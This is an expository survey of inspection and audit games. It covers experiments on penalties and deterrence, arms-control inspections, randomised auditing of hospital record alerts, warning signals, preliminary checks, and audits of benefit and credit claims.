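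Participants responded only partly to their own incentives. In the first experiment, inspections at the higher penalty were frequent enough that a thief lost about 3 points or more on average, yet at least a third of potential thieves usually stole. At the lower penalty, theft was profitable, yet about a third or more usually did not steal. Some may have chosen not to steal out of honesty, since the victims had earned their money and lost twice what the thief gained, but honesty doesn't explain why others stole when they could expect to lose points.

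Rauhut and Junker attribute the results to limited rationality. They simulated players who estimate the other side's behaviour from experience and mix a calculated decision with random noise. With no noise, the average rates matched the Nash equilibrium. As the noise increased, the penalty had more effect on theft and less on inspection. The simulations resembled the experiments when noise made up about half of each decision. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people are not fully rational. The fit is only approximate, and they acknowledge that the simulation results depend on the kind of noise they chose.

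Quantal response, the model of imperfect choice used for the Boston port patrols, has a similar effect. If both sides follow it with λ = 0.2, raising the penalty from 6 to 25 reduces theft from 59 to 28 per cent and inspection from 54 to 39 per cent. A player who makes fewer mistakes when they reduce his payoff more will respond to his own penalty even if his opponent is also adjusting. Neither explanation shows what experienced players would do, because participants had little time to learn in 15 rounds at each penalty.

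### Fines and bonuses

In Rauhut's design, the inspector gets the same reward whatever the penalty. The prediction changes if she keeps the violator's fine of 25 instead of receiving her reward of 10. She is then indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting when violations occur 5/25 = 20 per cent of the time, and doubling the fine halves the rates of both violations and inspections to 10 per cent. So even in theory, fines can deter without commitment if they also make inspections more profitable.

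A bonus for compliance increases violations if the inspector pays it. If she has to give 5 to anyone she inspects and finds complying, inspecting a complier costs her 10 instead of 5. With the original penalty and reward, the inspection rate then falls from 20 to 17 per cent, and the violation rate rises from 50 to 67 per cent.

Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014), in *Encouraging Compliance*, tested both predictions in a game between employers and workers. According to the Nottingham School of Economics' *Bankers, beware* (2011), they randomly paired more than 100 volunteers over a number of rounds. The worker chose high or low effort while the employer chose whether to inspect. In some versions, inspected workers received a bonus for high effort, and in others they paid a fine for low effort.

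Harsher fines almost halved shirking compared with a version that had neither fines nor bonuses. With bonuses, workers shirked slightly more often. Nosenzo explained that employers inspected less when they would have to pay for high effort, which offset any encouragement from the bonus. The combined earnings of employers and workers were almost 19 per cent higher with fines than with bonuses. Employers gained from the fines, but workers earned less than without them.

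Both effects went in the direction the theory predicts, though the harm from bonuses was small. These results don't support the briefing's broader claim that bonuses fail to make people work harder. An employer in this game can avoid paying a bonus by not inspecting, which isn't possible for a company that records every employee's sales anyway.

In both laboratory experiments, the inspectors decided again in every round whether to inspect. The experiments therefore test the game without commitment and do not show whether an announced inspection rate would have stopped violations.

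### Does a finite population resolve the paradox?

Ishikawa and Fontanari replace players who calculate their best strategy with a population of citizens and a population of inspectors who imitate their peers. At each step, two randomly chosen pairs, each a citizen and an inspector, play the game. If the second citizen did better than the first, the first copies the second's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in their payoffs. Inspectors copy one another in the same way.

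In very large populations, this produces endless cycles. Crime rises when few inspectors inspect, which makes inspections profitable. Crime then falls, and the inspectors stop inspecting again. The average crime rate over a cycle is still the inspection cost divided by the reward, whatever the penalty. In one set of calculations, a very high penalty raised the peak of the cycle so much that almost everyone was a criminal at that point.

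In a finite population, chance eventually eliminates one of the strategies on each side, so Ishikawa and Fontanari measured how often crime dies out. They ran 100,000 simulations for each setting, with 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors. At the start, half the citizens committed crimes and half the inspectors inspected. Crime nearly always disappeared when the penalty was either very high or barely larger than the gain from crime. It was most likely to spread to every citizen at intermediate penalties.

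This restores a role for punishment, but only under two strong assumptions. One is that people can only copy what somebody else is doing, so once the last criminal has reformed, nobody tries crime again, even if every inspector has stopped inspecting. Ishikawa and Fontanari's own stability analysis shows that criminals could invade such a population, because a single citizen who experimented with crime would profit and others would copy him.

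The other assumption concerns the speed of learning. To keep copying probabilities at or below 1, the model divides every payoff difference by the largest difference that either population could face. A high penalty increases this divisor. In simulations with a gain from crime of 4, an inspection cost of 1 and a reward of 4, an inspector who has wasted an inspection copies an idle colleague with probability 1/6 if the penalty is 10, but only 1/96 if it is 100. A punished criminal copies a law-abiding citizen with probability 1 in both cases.

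A harsher penalty for citizens therefore makes inspectors slower to react to their own losses, and Ishikawa and Fontanari partly attribute the disappearance of crime to this slowness. There is no obvious reason why real inspectors would behave this way. If they did, they would keep inspecting long after it had stopped benefiting them, almost as if they were committed to it, and so the penalty would deter crime.

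The paradox also returns when inspectors are very scarce, which Ishikawa and Fontanari consider the realistic case. Inspectors then adapt much faster than citizens, and the penalty does not affect the outcome. If crime starts below the equilibrium rate, inspectors soon stop inspecting and everyone becomes a criminal. If it starts above that rate, all of them inspect and crime dies out. The analysis shows that penalties can matter under a particular kind of learning, but it does not resolve the paradox.

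### Arms control and the inspector as leader

The study of commitment by inspectors began with arms control. In the RAND Corporation memorandum *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of events in a series, such as tremors under a nuclear test ban, any of which could be a secret explosion.

Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, allowed the inspector to announce a random plan in advance. He pointed out that the inspector is free to say how often she will inspect, whereas a country that has signed a treaty cannot openly threaten to break it. He also dropped the assumption that the game is zero-sum, because a violation is bad for the inspector even if she catches it.

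A game with two events and one inspection illustrates the method. Suppose that the country gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 1 from a detected one. The inspector loses 1 if a violation goes undetected and 0.5 if she detects it, which ends the game. If she uses her inspection on the first event, the country can safely violate at the second. If she saves it, the country has to comply at the second.

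Let p be the probability that the inspector inspects the first event. Violating at once is worth (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p to the country. Waiting is worth p, because the country can violate undetected later only if the inspector has used up her inspection. The two options are worth the same when p = 1/3.

The inspector inspects the first event with probability 1/3 whether or not she can commit. Without commitment, the country violates at the first event with probability 2/3, and she expects to lose 2/3. With commitment, the country complies at the first event and violates at the second only if no inspection remains, so she expects to lose 1/3. The country expects to gain 1/3 either way.

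von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proved that this pattern holds for any number of events and inspections, and for countries that plan several violations of different value. A country facing a committed inspector complies for as long as she has inspections left, so she never catches a violation.

If the number of inspections is fixed, the country can count them and wait until they run out. Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead specify an overall frequency of inspection and a public random device. Inspections would then never run out, and the figure could stay at 21 per cent indefinitely, as in the simple game.

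### Keeping to the announced plan

A committed inspector who deters everyone is always tempted to stop, because in the simple game each inspection costs her 5 and finds nothing. If violations also cost her 20 each, stopping openly would still be foolish, because her average loss would rise from about 1 per round to 10. Reputation could therefore substitute for a binding commitment, as long as the other side notices when she lapses.

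Lukyanov (2025), in *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game*, studies a version in which both sides build reputations. A sender can tell the truth or deceive, and a receiver can trust or pay to check. Some senders are always honest and some receivers always check, while the rest act strategically. Everyone sees whether the receiver checked, but only a check reveals a deception, and that discovery ends the relationship.

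In equilibrium, the receiver checks when her belief that the sender is honest is low enough, and the sender deceives only when he thinks the receiver is unlikely to be vigilant. Each clean check, one that finds no deception, strengthens the sender's reputation. Suppose the receiver at first thinks the sender is equally likely to be honest or strategic, and a strategic sender deceives half the time. By Bayes' rule, one clean check raises the probability that the sender is honest from 1/2 to 2/3, and three raise it to 8/9. Checks therefore become rarer as the good record grows, and detected deceptions tend to cluster after bursts of checking.

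This tapering saves money if the sender really is honest, but it also gives a strategic sender a reason to behave well until the checks stop. The receiver checks over a wider range of beliefs when the gain from deception is larger, and over a narrower range when checking costs more. Lukyanov also shows that a temporary punishment of suitable length can replace ending the relationship without changing when either side acts. The paper is theoretical, so the match Lukyanov suggests with real auditors still has to be tested.

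In this model, a single missed check destroys the receiver's reputation for vigilance, because a vigilant receiver always checks. An inspector committed to checking on a random 20 per cent of days, by contrast, skips four days in five by design. Over 50 days, she should make about ten inspections, give or take three. If she cut her rate to 15 per cent, she would make seven or eight on average, which the other side could not distinguish from chance. A small lapse is therefore hard to notice and poses less of a threat to her reputation.

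Published rules help because the other side knows what to expect. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, assume that the inspector tells the other side her procedures in advance, and Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995), in *Inspection Games*, consider this kind of leadership a natural fit for inspection problems. But publishing a rate doesn't commit the inspector to it unless someone can verify it. Von Stengel describes a "roulette wheel" whose odds both sides can check and whose result decides whether an inspection takes place, so the other side doesn't have to infer the rate from a few weeks of visits.

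Audit software can do the same job if it makes the draw and keeps a record that the inspector cannot alter. It needs the record because inspectors can ignore a draw. Officers at Los Angeles airport could override ARMOR's draws, and a hospital manager short of staff could ignore the list of records a program had selected for audit. An outside body that compares the draws with the inspections carried out would notice the first missed inspection, without waiting for a pattern.

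## Prioritising alerts about snooping and fraud

When a hospital audits the use of patient records, software first picks out the uses that look suspicious. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, staff open records about 1.8 million times on a working day and the software raises more than 30,000 alerts, according to *Get Your Workload in Order*. The software may raise an alert because the employee and the patient share a surname or an address, work in the same department, or live within half a mile of each other. Most alerts have an innocent explanation, such as a nurse treating a neighbour, and privacy officers have time to investigate only a few.

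Banks have the same problem with fraud alerts, as do companies with alerts about network intrusions. Less sensitive software would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real attacks. Investigators therefore usually rank alerts by how suspicious they look or how much harm the suspected violation would do, and work down the list until they run out of time. Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019) point out in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* that a determined attacker can exploit any fixed ranking by choosing an attack whose alerts investigators rarely reach.

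### A random order with caps

*Get Your Workload in Order* makes the ranking random. In its model, each employee chooses which patient's record to open, if any, and that choice determines which type of alert the software is likely to raise. The auditor knows from past logs how many innocent alerts of each type to expect, but the number varies from day to day. Before the day's alerts arrive, she commits to a cap on the effort she will spend on each type and a probability for each order in which she might investigate the types.

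Suppose the software raises ten alerts a day about celebrities' records and ten about co-workers' records, and the auditor can investigate only ten of the twenty. An employee gains 6 from an undetected look at a celebrity's record and 4 from an undetected look at a co-worker's, and loses 5 if caught.

| Order of investigation | Chance of audit, celebrity | Chance of audit, co-worker | Employee's payoff, celebrity | Employee's payoff, co-worker |
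|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities always first | 100% | 0 | −5 | 4 |
| Co-workers always first | 0 | 100% | 6 | −5 |
| Celebrities first on 55% of days | 55% | 45% | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Either fixed order leaves one kind of snooping completely safe. The random order deters both with the same amount of work.

The caps matter because the number of alerts varies. Suppose there are either 5 or 15 celebrity alerts, with equal probability, and the auditor always investigates them first. On a quiet day she investigates all 5, along with 5 of the co-worker alerts. On a busy day she investigates 10 of the 15 and none of the co-worker alerts. On average, she audits a look at a celebrity's record with probability 83 per cent and a look at a co-worker's with probability 25 per cent, so the employee opens the co-worker's record. If the auditor stops after 5 celebrity alerts every day, the probabilities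 are 67 and 50 per cent, which deters both kinds of snooping even though the order is fixed.

### Finding the orders and the caps

The researchers proved that finding the best plan is NP-hard even if the auditor may use only one order. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, which involves packing the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. In the proof, each type raises exactly one alert a day, and only one type of snooping tempts each employee. The time needed to investigate a type is its weight, and the number of employees this deters is its value. The auditor has to choose the set of types that deters the most employees and can be investigated within the day.

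The researchers solve for the orders and the caps separately. For fixed caps, a linear program finds the best probability for each order, but seven types can be ordered in 5,040 ways. The algorithm therefore uses column generation, as ASPEN does for air marshals, to add useful orders one by one. It builds each order one type at a time, always adding the type that helps most at that point, which is fast but can miss the best order. Another search sets the caps. It starts with caps so high that they rarely matter and lowers them in steps, first one at a time and then in groups, as long as this reduces the auditor's loss.

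The researchers tested the method on an invented problem small enough to solve exactly, with five employees, eight records and four types of alert. With steps of 20 per cent, the combined method came within 1 per cent of the best payoff on average, and the search for caps examined only about 2.5 per cent of the possibilities.

### Tests on hospital and credit data

The hospital test used Vanderbilt's logs for 28 working days in 2017. It covered seven types of alert, which together produced about 420 a day, so the figure of 30,000 presumably includes many other types. The researchers sampled 50 employees and 50 patients and assumed that all the employees would snoop if they expected to gain from it. They set the gain from undetected snooping at 10 to 27, depending on the type of alert, and the penalty at 15.

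They compared the optimised plan with three simpler ones, for budgets of 10 to 100 audits a day. Investigating the most harmful types first did very badly, because employees could predict what the auditor would leave out. Choosing the order at random, with good caps, also lost substantially more than the optimised plan. The best of the three used random caps and the best orders for those caps, but was still clearly worse than the optimised plan. At 20 audits a day, the order made little difference because the caps ruled out four of the seven types.

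The optimised plan deterred every employee once there were at least 90 audits a day. That is surprisingly few, because with these payoffs and the average number of alerts, making all seven alert types unattractive would take about 180. Variation in the number of alerts would reduce that somewhat, and the 50 employees may not have been able to trigger every type.

The second test used a public set of 1,000 German credit applications. The researchers defined five types of alert, such as an applicant without a checking account, and let 100 applicants choose one of eight purposes for their application. With budgets of 10 to 250 audits, the optimised plan's loss again fell to zero, and investigating the costliest types first again did poorly.

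These tests used real records, but the researchers chose the payoffs, which they call ad hoc, and simulated the snoopers and fraudsters. Like the attackers in the airport simulations, these adversaries responded perfectly to the plan. The logs cannot show how many real employees study the auditor's habits.

### An attacker who can see the queue

In that model, the employee acts before anyone knows how many alerts the day will bring. Tong and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who sees the innocent alerts already in the queue and knows what investigators have done in the past and how they choose before attacking. This attacker can wait for a day with unusually many innocent alerts of the right type. The investigators see only the number of alerts of each type.

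An attack can raise several alerts, and investigating any one of them exposes it. If an attack raises one of ten alerts of the same type and investigators pick three at random, they miss it 70 per cent of the time. If it raises two of the ten, they miss it 47 per cent of the time (8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8).

A plan now has to specify what to do for every possible queue, so even writing one down is impractical. Tong and colleagues represent each plan as a neural network that takes the state of the queue as its input. The investigators' network returns the share of the budget to spend on each type of alert, and the attacker's network returns a probability for each attack. Reinforcement learning trains both networks by trying actions in a simulation and adjusting towards those that give better results.

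A procedure called the double oracle combines the networks into a random plan. It starts with one simple plan for each side and solves the small game restricted to those plans. It then trains a new network for each side to do as well as possible against the other side's current mixture of plans, adds both networks to the game and solves it again. It repeats these steps until new networks no longer bring a noticeable improvement, which took fewer than 15 rounds in the experiments.

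The researchers tested the method on network traffic monitored by Suricata, an open-source intrusion detection program, and on a machine-learning fraud detector. In both settings, the investigators' expected loss was lower than with the alternatives. It remained lower in nearly all cases when some assumptions about the attacker, such as its budget, were wrong. However, the strongest attacker in these tests was a network trained by the same method, so a real attacker might find a better response than any found in training.

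### Warnings that are usually empty

Ranking alerts helps the defender use her audits well. *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games* (Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2015) shows how she can also try to change the attacker's mind at the last moment by revealing some of what she knows.

Suppose that 9 air marshals protect 20 equally important flights. If the attacker chooses a flight without a marshal, he gets 1 and the defender gets −2. If there is a marshal on board, he gets −1 and the defender gets 1. Each flight has a 45 per cent chance of having a marshal, so an attack is worth 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1 to the attacker on average. He therefore attacks, and the defender gets −0.65 on average. With one more marshal, an attack would be worth nothing to him on average, and he could choose not to attack.

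The defender can make up for most of the missing marshal with announcements. The captain announces a marshal on every flight that has one, and also on 9 out of 11 flights that have none. Passengers therefore hear the announcement on 90 per cent of flights, and it is true half the time. An attacker who hears it expects to gain nothing from going ahead, so he gives up. If that isn't enough to deter him, the captain can make slightly fewer false announcements. On the other 10 per cent of flights there is no announcement, so the attacker knows there is no marshal and attacks. The defender's average payoff rises from −0.65 to −0.2, and the attacker still gets 0.1.

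Let D and A be the defender's and the attacker's payoffs, with the subscript c for a covered target and u for an uncovered one. If the attacker would otherwise attack, Xu and colleagues proved that announcements help exactly when

D_c × A_u < A_c × D_u

In the example, the left side is 1 and the right side is 2. In a zero-sum game the two sides are always equal, so announcements are useless. Announcements work by steering both players away from attacks that the defender wants to avoid and that are worth nothing to the attacker, and a zero-sum game has no attacks that both would be better off avoiding. When the attacker would otherwise stay away and the inequality is reversed, the defender can use announcements to lure him into a trap.

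### Warnings in a hospital

In 2018 Vanderbilt introduced a "break the glass" rule for the records of celebrities and other public figures, with a pop-up warning that prompted staff to give a reason. *To Warn or Not to Warn* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) models how a hospital could decide when to show such a warning.

In the flight example, the captain knows whether there is a marshal on board, but the hospital has to warn the employee hours before it decides which of the day's alerts to audit. The warning still has an effect because the hospital commits to auditing warned employees more often than others.

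Yan and colleagues give payoffs for opening the record of a patient with the same surname. An audited violation is worth 100 to the hospital and −2,000 to the employee, and an unaudited one is worth −400 to the hospital and 400 to the employee. The employee would stop snooping if the chance of an audit were at least 1/6. Suppose the hospital can audit only 10 per cent of these alerts.

| | No warnings | With warnings |
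|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts that trigger a warning | 0 | 60% |
| Chance of audit after a warning | – | 1/6 |
| Chance of audit without a warning | 10% | 0 |
| Snooper's average payoff | 160 | 160 |
| Hospital's average payoff | −350 | −160 |

Five out of six warnings are not followed by an audit, but a snooper who sees a warning still gains nothing by continuing. The hospital cuts its loss by more than half without doing more audits. However, an employee who sees no warning can snoop with no risk of being audited.

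A snooper might therefore keep trying until no warning appears. If nothing stopped this, he would always gain 400 and the hospital would lose 400, which is worse than having no warnings. Yan and colleagues reply that giving up after a warning reveals who the snooper is, and they reserve 1 or 5 per cent of the budget for investigating people who try again. But in Vanderbilt's logs, users gave up after 18.6 per cent of warnings, and most of them were presumably innocent. Giving up is therefore weak evidence on its own, and the defence depends on investigating second attempts.

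Warnings also do harm when innocent users give up, since they may have needed the record for their work. The same-surname rule raises about 197 alerts a day, and warning 60 per cent of those users would make about 22 of them give up. The warnings in the example improve the hospital's payoff by 190 before counting this harm, so they are worthwhile only if each lost access reduces the payoff by less than about 8.7. This assumes one snooping attempt a day. With one every ten days, the limit falls to about 0.87.

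### Results on hospital logs

Yan and colleagues tested the warnings on 56 working days of Vanderbilt logs from 2017, which contained 10.75 million accesses and produced about 460 alerts a day. An expert advised on the size of the payoffs. The program handled each alert as it arrived, using the logs of the previous 41 working days to predict how many more would come that day and decide how much of the budget to save for them. It took 0.06 seconds per alert, so users would not notice a delay.

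A snooper could exploit such predictions by waiting until late in the evening, when the program predicts no more alerts and has used up its budget. To prevent this, the researchers stop lowering the prediction once it falls below a certain level, so that some of the budget always remains.

The table shows how much the warnings reduced the hospital's expected loss over 15 test days, compared with a program that chose audits in the same way but gave no warnings.

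| Audits per day | Lost access costs 1, 1% of budget reserved | Lost access costs 10, 5% of budget reserved |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 16% | 3% |
| 50 | 47% | 31% |
| 70 | 77% | 62% |

Warnings help most when the hospital can do a fair number of audits, because each audit can make several warnings credible. Warnings are hardly worth having when audits are few and lost accesses do a lot of harm.

These are calculated payoffs for a single, perfectly rational snooper whose motives the hospital knows. The times and types of the alerts and the rate at which users gave up were real, but no employee saw the optimised warnings. Staff who got used to them might give up less often, whether or not they were snooping.

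### When warnings lose credibility

If snoopers stop believing the warnings, the hospital loses everything it gained from them. In the example, a snooper who ignores the warning faces the same overall 10 per cent chance of an audit as before, and the hospital's payoff returns to −350. The hospital also still loses the innocent users who give up. Xu and colleagues argue that this gives the defender a reason to keep her word.

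Like the committed inspectors in arms control, however, the auditor never catches anyone and will be tempted to break her commitment. All the snooping happens where no warning was given, and she never audits there. If she moved her audits there to find more violations, people would have no reason to heed the warnings.

Staff cannot easily tell whether the auditor is carrying out the audits she promised. Even if she is, someone who clicks through three warnings has a 58 per cent chance of escaping an audit all three times, so staff will hear many stories from colleagues about warnings that led to no audit.

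*Strategic Signaling for Utility Control in Audit Games* (Chen, Hu and Jiang, 2022) proposes a method for hospitals that cannot predict how an attacker will respond. It assumes that the attacker gains from an attack even if the auditor catches it, so a warning alone does not deter him. The same attacker returns repeatedly, and the auditor sets her probabilities of warning and auditing according to what both sides did in the previous round. With a suitable choice of probabilities, known as a zero-determinant strategy, she can limit the attacker's average payoff whatever he does. The evidence for this method comes entirely from simulations.

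### Cheap checks before the audit

An auditor can also look for clues before she commits to a full audit, for example by interviewing a few employees or skimming the documents. *The Power of Initial Investigation in Audit Games* (Liu and Shen, 2026) adds this stage to the audit game, but with fixed penalties instead of a punishment rate that the defender chooses. The defender has one budget for preliminary checks and another for audits. She announces her plan for both, and the attacker then chooses a target. She carries out the checks and uses the results to decide what to audit.

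A check may miss a violation or find a clue where there was no violation. It is more likely to find a clue at a target that someone has attacked. Liu and Shen show that the defender loses nothing by always auditing a target where she has found a clue.

Preliminary checks reduce the number of audits of targets that nobody attacks. Suppose the defender needs a 40 per cent chance of auditing a certain record if an employee misuses it, because anything less would make it the most tempting record. Without preliminary checks, she has to audit it 40 per cent of the time, although on most days there is nothing to find. Now suppose a check finds a clue with probability 80 per cent if there has been a violation and 20 per cent if there hasn't. She checks the record half the time and audits it only if she finds a clue. A violation still leads to an audit with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 per cent, but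 when there is no violation, she audits the record only 10 per cent of the time.

The auditor has saved 0.3 of an audit by using half a check. If a check costs a tenth as much as an audit, she has spent 0.05 of the cost of an audit to save 0.3. In general, when she audits only after finding a clue, each check saves as many audits as the difference between the two probabilities, which is 0.6 here. A check is worth making if it costs less than that fraction of an audit.

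The same reasoning explains why the best plan never checks the target that the defender expects the attacker to choose. If a violation is certain there and she wants a 40 per cent chance of auditing it, she will carry out 0.4 audits there on average whether or not a clue prompts them, so a check would cost money without saving any audits. She gets more from checking the other targets and using the audits she saves to protect every target better.

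This relies on her prediction being right. Several targets are usually equally attractive to the attacker, and the model assumes that he picks the one she prefers. If he chooses a record that she does check, the clues will still lead her to audit it 40 per cent of the time. But she will need 0.3 more audits on average than she had budgeted for.

### Computing and testing the two-stage plan

With 50 targets there are about 10^15 possible combinations of clues, and a full plan needs audit probabilities for every one. Liu and Shen proved that the decision about each target only needs to depend on the clue there and the clue at the target the defender expects the attacker to choose. Finding the best plan of this kind is still a non-convex problem, so they simplified further by letting each decision depend only on the target's own clue. The resulting plan may not be the best possible, but it is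 easier to calculate and follow.

The algorithm assumes each target in turn is the one attacked and searches for the lowest payoff to which the defender can hold the attacker. For each payoff it tries, a convex program finds the fewest audits needed to hold the attacker to it. Binary search works here, unlike in the search for the best punishment rate, because the number of audits needed falls steadily as the permitted payoff rises.

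Liu and Shen averaged their results over 100 random games. In the main experiment, with 50 targets, the audit budget was 5 and the budget for preliminary checks was only 0.1. A check cost 10 to 50 per cent as much as an audit, and its false-alarm rate was 10 to 50 per cent of the rate at which it detected real violations. The checks improved the defender's payoff considerably when they were cheap and accurate. In games with 30 to 50 targets, her payoff also rose as she spent more on checks.

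Some improvement was inevitable, because the defender with preliminary checks had the same audit budget as the one without, plus extra money for the checks. Another experiment made the comparison fairer by measuring how large an audit budget a defender without checks would need to do equally well. With an audit budget of 1, spending between 0.01 and 0.05 on checks always saved more than it cost.

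The payoffs, audit costs and detection rates in these experiments were all random numbers, drawn independently. A few of the 50 targets are therefore likely to have unusually reliable checks, and the defender can achieve a lot with a small budget if she can spend it on those. She also knew exactly how reliable each check was, whereas a real auditor would have to estimate this from past cases, most of which she never investigated fully. In the model, the chance of finding a clue depends only on the target, but an experienced fraudster might choose the violation that leaves the fewest clues.

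## False claims for benefits, credit and tax relief

Anyone who claims a benefit, a loan or a tax deduction must file a report, and the auditor decides which reports to check. In the United States, for example, Supplemental Security Income pays a monthly sum to people who declare less than $2,000 in countable assets and meet other requirements. Checking every declaration would cost too much, so some applicants can hide savings and hope to avoid an audit. The targets in this game are the possible reports, and the agency chooses an audit probability for each one.

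A benefits agency faces thousands of claimants at once, unlike the hospital in the audit game, which faced one employee and one violation. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) look for audit plans that work well even if claimants settle on the equilibrium that is worst for the agency.

### Who lies, and about what

Each claimant has a true type, such as an income bracket, and the agency pays more for some types than for others. It knows what share of claimants belongs to each type, but not which type a particular claimant is. It announces the audit probabilities, and the claimants then file their reports. Each audit costs a fixed amount and always reveals whether the report is true. An honest claimant receives the payment for their type with or without an audit. A false report is worth

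payment for that report − c × penalty for that report

where c is the probability of an audit. The penalty is at least as large as the payment, so nobody would lie if an audit were certain.

A false report has the same value whoever files it, so all liars choose the most valuable one. Claimants lie if their honest payment is below that value and tell the truth if it is above. The audit plan therefore divides the population at a single threshold.

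Suppose the payments are $100, $200 and $300 and the penalties are $200, $300 and $400. If the agency audits half of the $300 claims and nothing else, a false claim for $300 is worth 300 − 0.5 × 400 = $100, but a false claim for $200 is worth the full $200, so everyone in the lowest bracket claims $200. Nearly half of the audits are wasted, because auditing just over a quarter of the $300 claims would have been enough to make a false $200 claim worth more than a false $300 claim.

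To avoid this waste, the agency equalises the value of false reports. If it wants no false report to be worth more than u, it sets

c = (payment − u) / penalty

for every report that pays more than u, and does not audit the rest. With u at $100, it audits a third of the $200 claims and half of the $300 claims. The defender in the basic game did something similar when she made two targets equally attractive.

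The agency still has to choose u. For a given group of liars and a given false report, the agency's payoff changes linearly with u, so the best value lies at one end of the range, just above or just below some type's honest payment. Das and colleagues' algorithm therefore tries each possible lowest honest type with each report the liars might choose. It steers the liars to that report by auditing the other reports very slightly more. With 50 types, there are only about 2,500 plans to compare.

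### An example with no best plan

In Das and colleagues' example, half the claimants are low type and half are high type. The payments are 1 and 2, the penalties are 3 and 4, and an audit costs 1. An honest claim is worth 3 to the agency if low and 4 if high, before the payment, and a false claim is worth nothing. The agency never audits low claims, because nobody gains by making one falsely.

Let c be the audit probability for high claims. A low claimant gets 1 from honesty and 2 − 4c from a false claim, so they do better by lying when c is below 1/4. If everyone is honest, the agency gets 3 − 1 = 2 from each low claimant and 4 − 2 − c from each high claimant, for an average of (4 − c)/2. If all the low claimants lie, the agency gets −2 + 4c − c from each of them, and its average over all claimants is c.

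| Audit probability, high claims | Low claimants | Agency's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | lie | 0 |
| 0.20 | lie | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | indifferent | between 0.25 and 1.875 |
| 0.26 | honest | 1.87 |
| 0.30 | honest | 1.85 |
| 1 | honest | 1.50 |

At exactly 1/4, low claimants do equally well by lying or telling the truth, so any mixture of the two is an equilibrium. In the worst equilibrium for the agency, they all lie and it gets 0.25. Just above 1/4, they are all honest and it gets almost 1.875. No plan is optimal, because the agency can always improve on a probability above 1/4 by moving a little closer to 1/4. The agency therefore chooses a margin, and the algorithm returns a plan whose payoff is within that margin of 1.875.

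Under the strong Stackelberg assumption, claimants would break the tie in the agency's favour. The agency would then audit exactly 1/4 of the high claims and get exactly 1.875. Das and colleagues proved that the optimistic and pessimistic assumptions lead to the same limit whenever penalties rise proportionally no faster than payments. This holds here because the higher payment is double the lower one, while the penalty for the higher claim is only a third larger than for the lower one.

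In practice the agency should set its audit probability more than slightly above the minimum needed to keep claimants honest. Suppose it often fails to collect the whole penalty, so that the penalty averages 3.5 instead of 4. At an audit probability of 0.26, all the low claimants then lie and the agency's payoff is about 0.2. At 0.30 they are still honest. If the penalty does average 4, auditing at 0.30 instead of 0.26 lowers the agency's payoff by only 0.02.

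Sometimes the agency should not try to stop the lying, because deterrence requires auditing honest high claimants, which is poor value when there are few low claimants to deter. In the example, if fewer than 1 in 17 claimants are of the low type, the agency does best to audit nobody and pay the false claims. If it cared about total welfare, it would tolerate lying up to a share of 1 in 13, because an overpayment would then count as a transfer to the claimant and not a loss. In simulations with up to 200 types, Das and colleagues also found that plans that maximised the agency's own payoff audited more and allowed fewer false reports than plans that maximised welfare.

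### Safety in numbers

When the agency fixes the audit probabilities, a claimant's best report does not depend on what other claimants do. When it has a fixed number of audits, it does. Suppose there are 1,000 claimants in the two-type example and the agency can audit 200 of them. If everyone is honest, 500 claims are high and the agency can audit 40 per cent of them, so nobody gains by lying. If everyone claims to be of the high type, the agency can audit only 20 per cent. A false claim is then worth 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 1.2, compared with 1 for an honest claim, so the false claimants have no reason to change. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the agency's plan does not determine which one occurs.

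Das and colleagues calculated the audit budget needed to rule out an equilibrium in which everyone lies. The agency must be able to audit a share of all claimants larger than the extra payment for the top report divided by the penalty for making that report falsely. In the example this ratio is 1/4, so the agency needs more than 250 audits. With fewer than 250, everyone lying is an equilibrium whatever the agency does.

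With a larger budget, the agency can make its audits depend on the number of high claims. If exactly 500 arrive, it audits a quarter of them. If more arrive, it spends its whole budget on them, which makes lying unprofitable even if everyone does it. Honesty is then the only equilibrium, and the agency never has to carry out its threat. But the agency needs to know how many honest high claims to expect. In a recession, honest claims for unemployment benefits would rise, and the agency would respond as if many people were lying.

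If the agency can set any audit probability and pay for each audit, waiting to see the reports helps only slightly, by letting it reach 1.875 exactly rather than get arbitrarily close. An agency that does not know the share of each type can learn from repeated rounds of claims. Das and colleagues give a method whose average loss per round, compared with the best fixed plan in hindsight, shrinks towards zero.

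### Higher penalties without a cost

Raising penalties or making audits cheaper never lowers the agency's payoff in this model. If the penalty for a false high claim doubles to 8, the agency can halve its audits. An audit probability just over 1/8 then deters lying, and the agency's payoff approaches 1.94. In general, when a penalty rises by some factor, the agency can divide the corresponding audit probability by that factor. Claimants then face the same average penalty and behave as before, but the agency pays for fewer audits.

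The hospital in the audit game had a reason to limit punishment because a harsh policy lowered its payoff by *ax*. Here, imposing penalties carries no such loss and audits never accuse an honest person, so the model again favors Becker's large fines and rare checks. Das and colleagues' list of problems for later research includes verification errors and the design of the payment rule, which they take as given.

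### Designing the score and the audits together

A lender usually chooses its own rule for approving loans. It might add up points for income, qualifications and savings and approve anyone above a certain total. Applicants then have a reason to exaggerate each item it counts. Researchers who study this problem, known as strategic classification, have mostly assumed that the scoring rule is the lender's only defence. They advise giving less weight to useful information that is easy to fake, or ignoring it, which harms the honest applicants it would have helped. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) also lets the lender choose audits and penalties.

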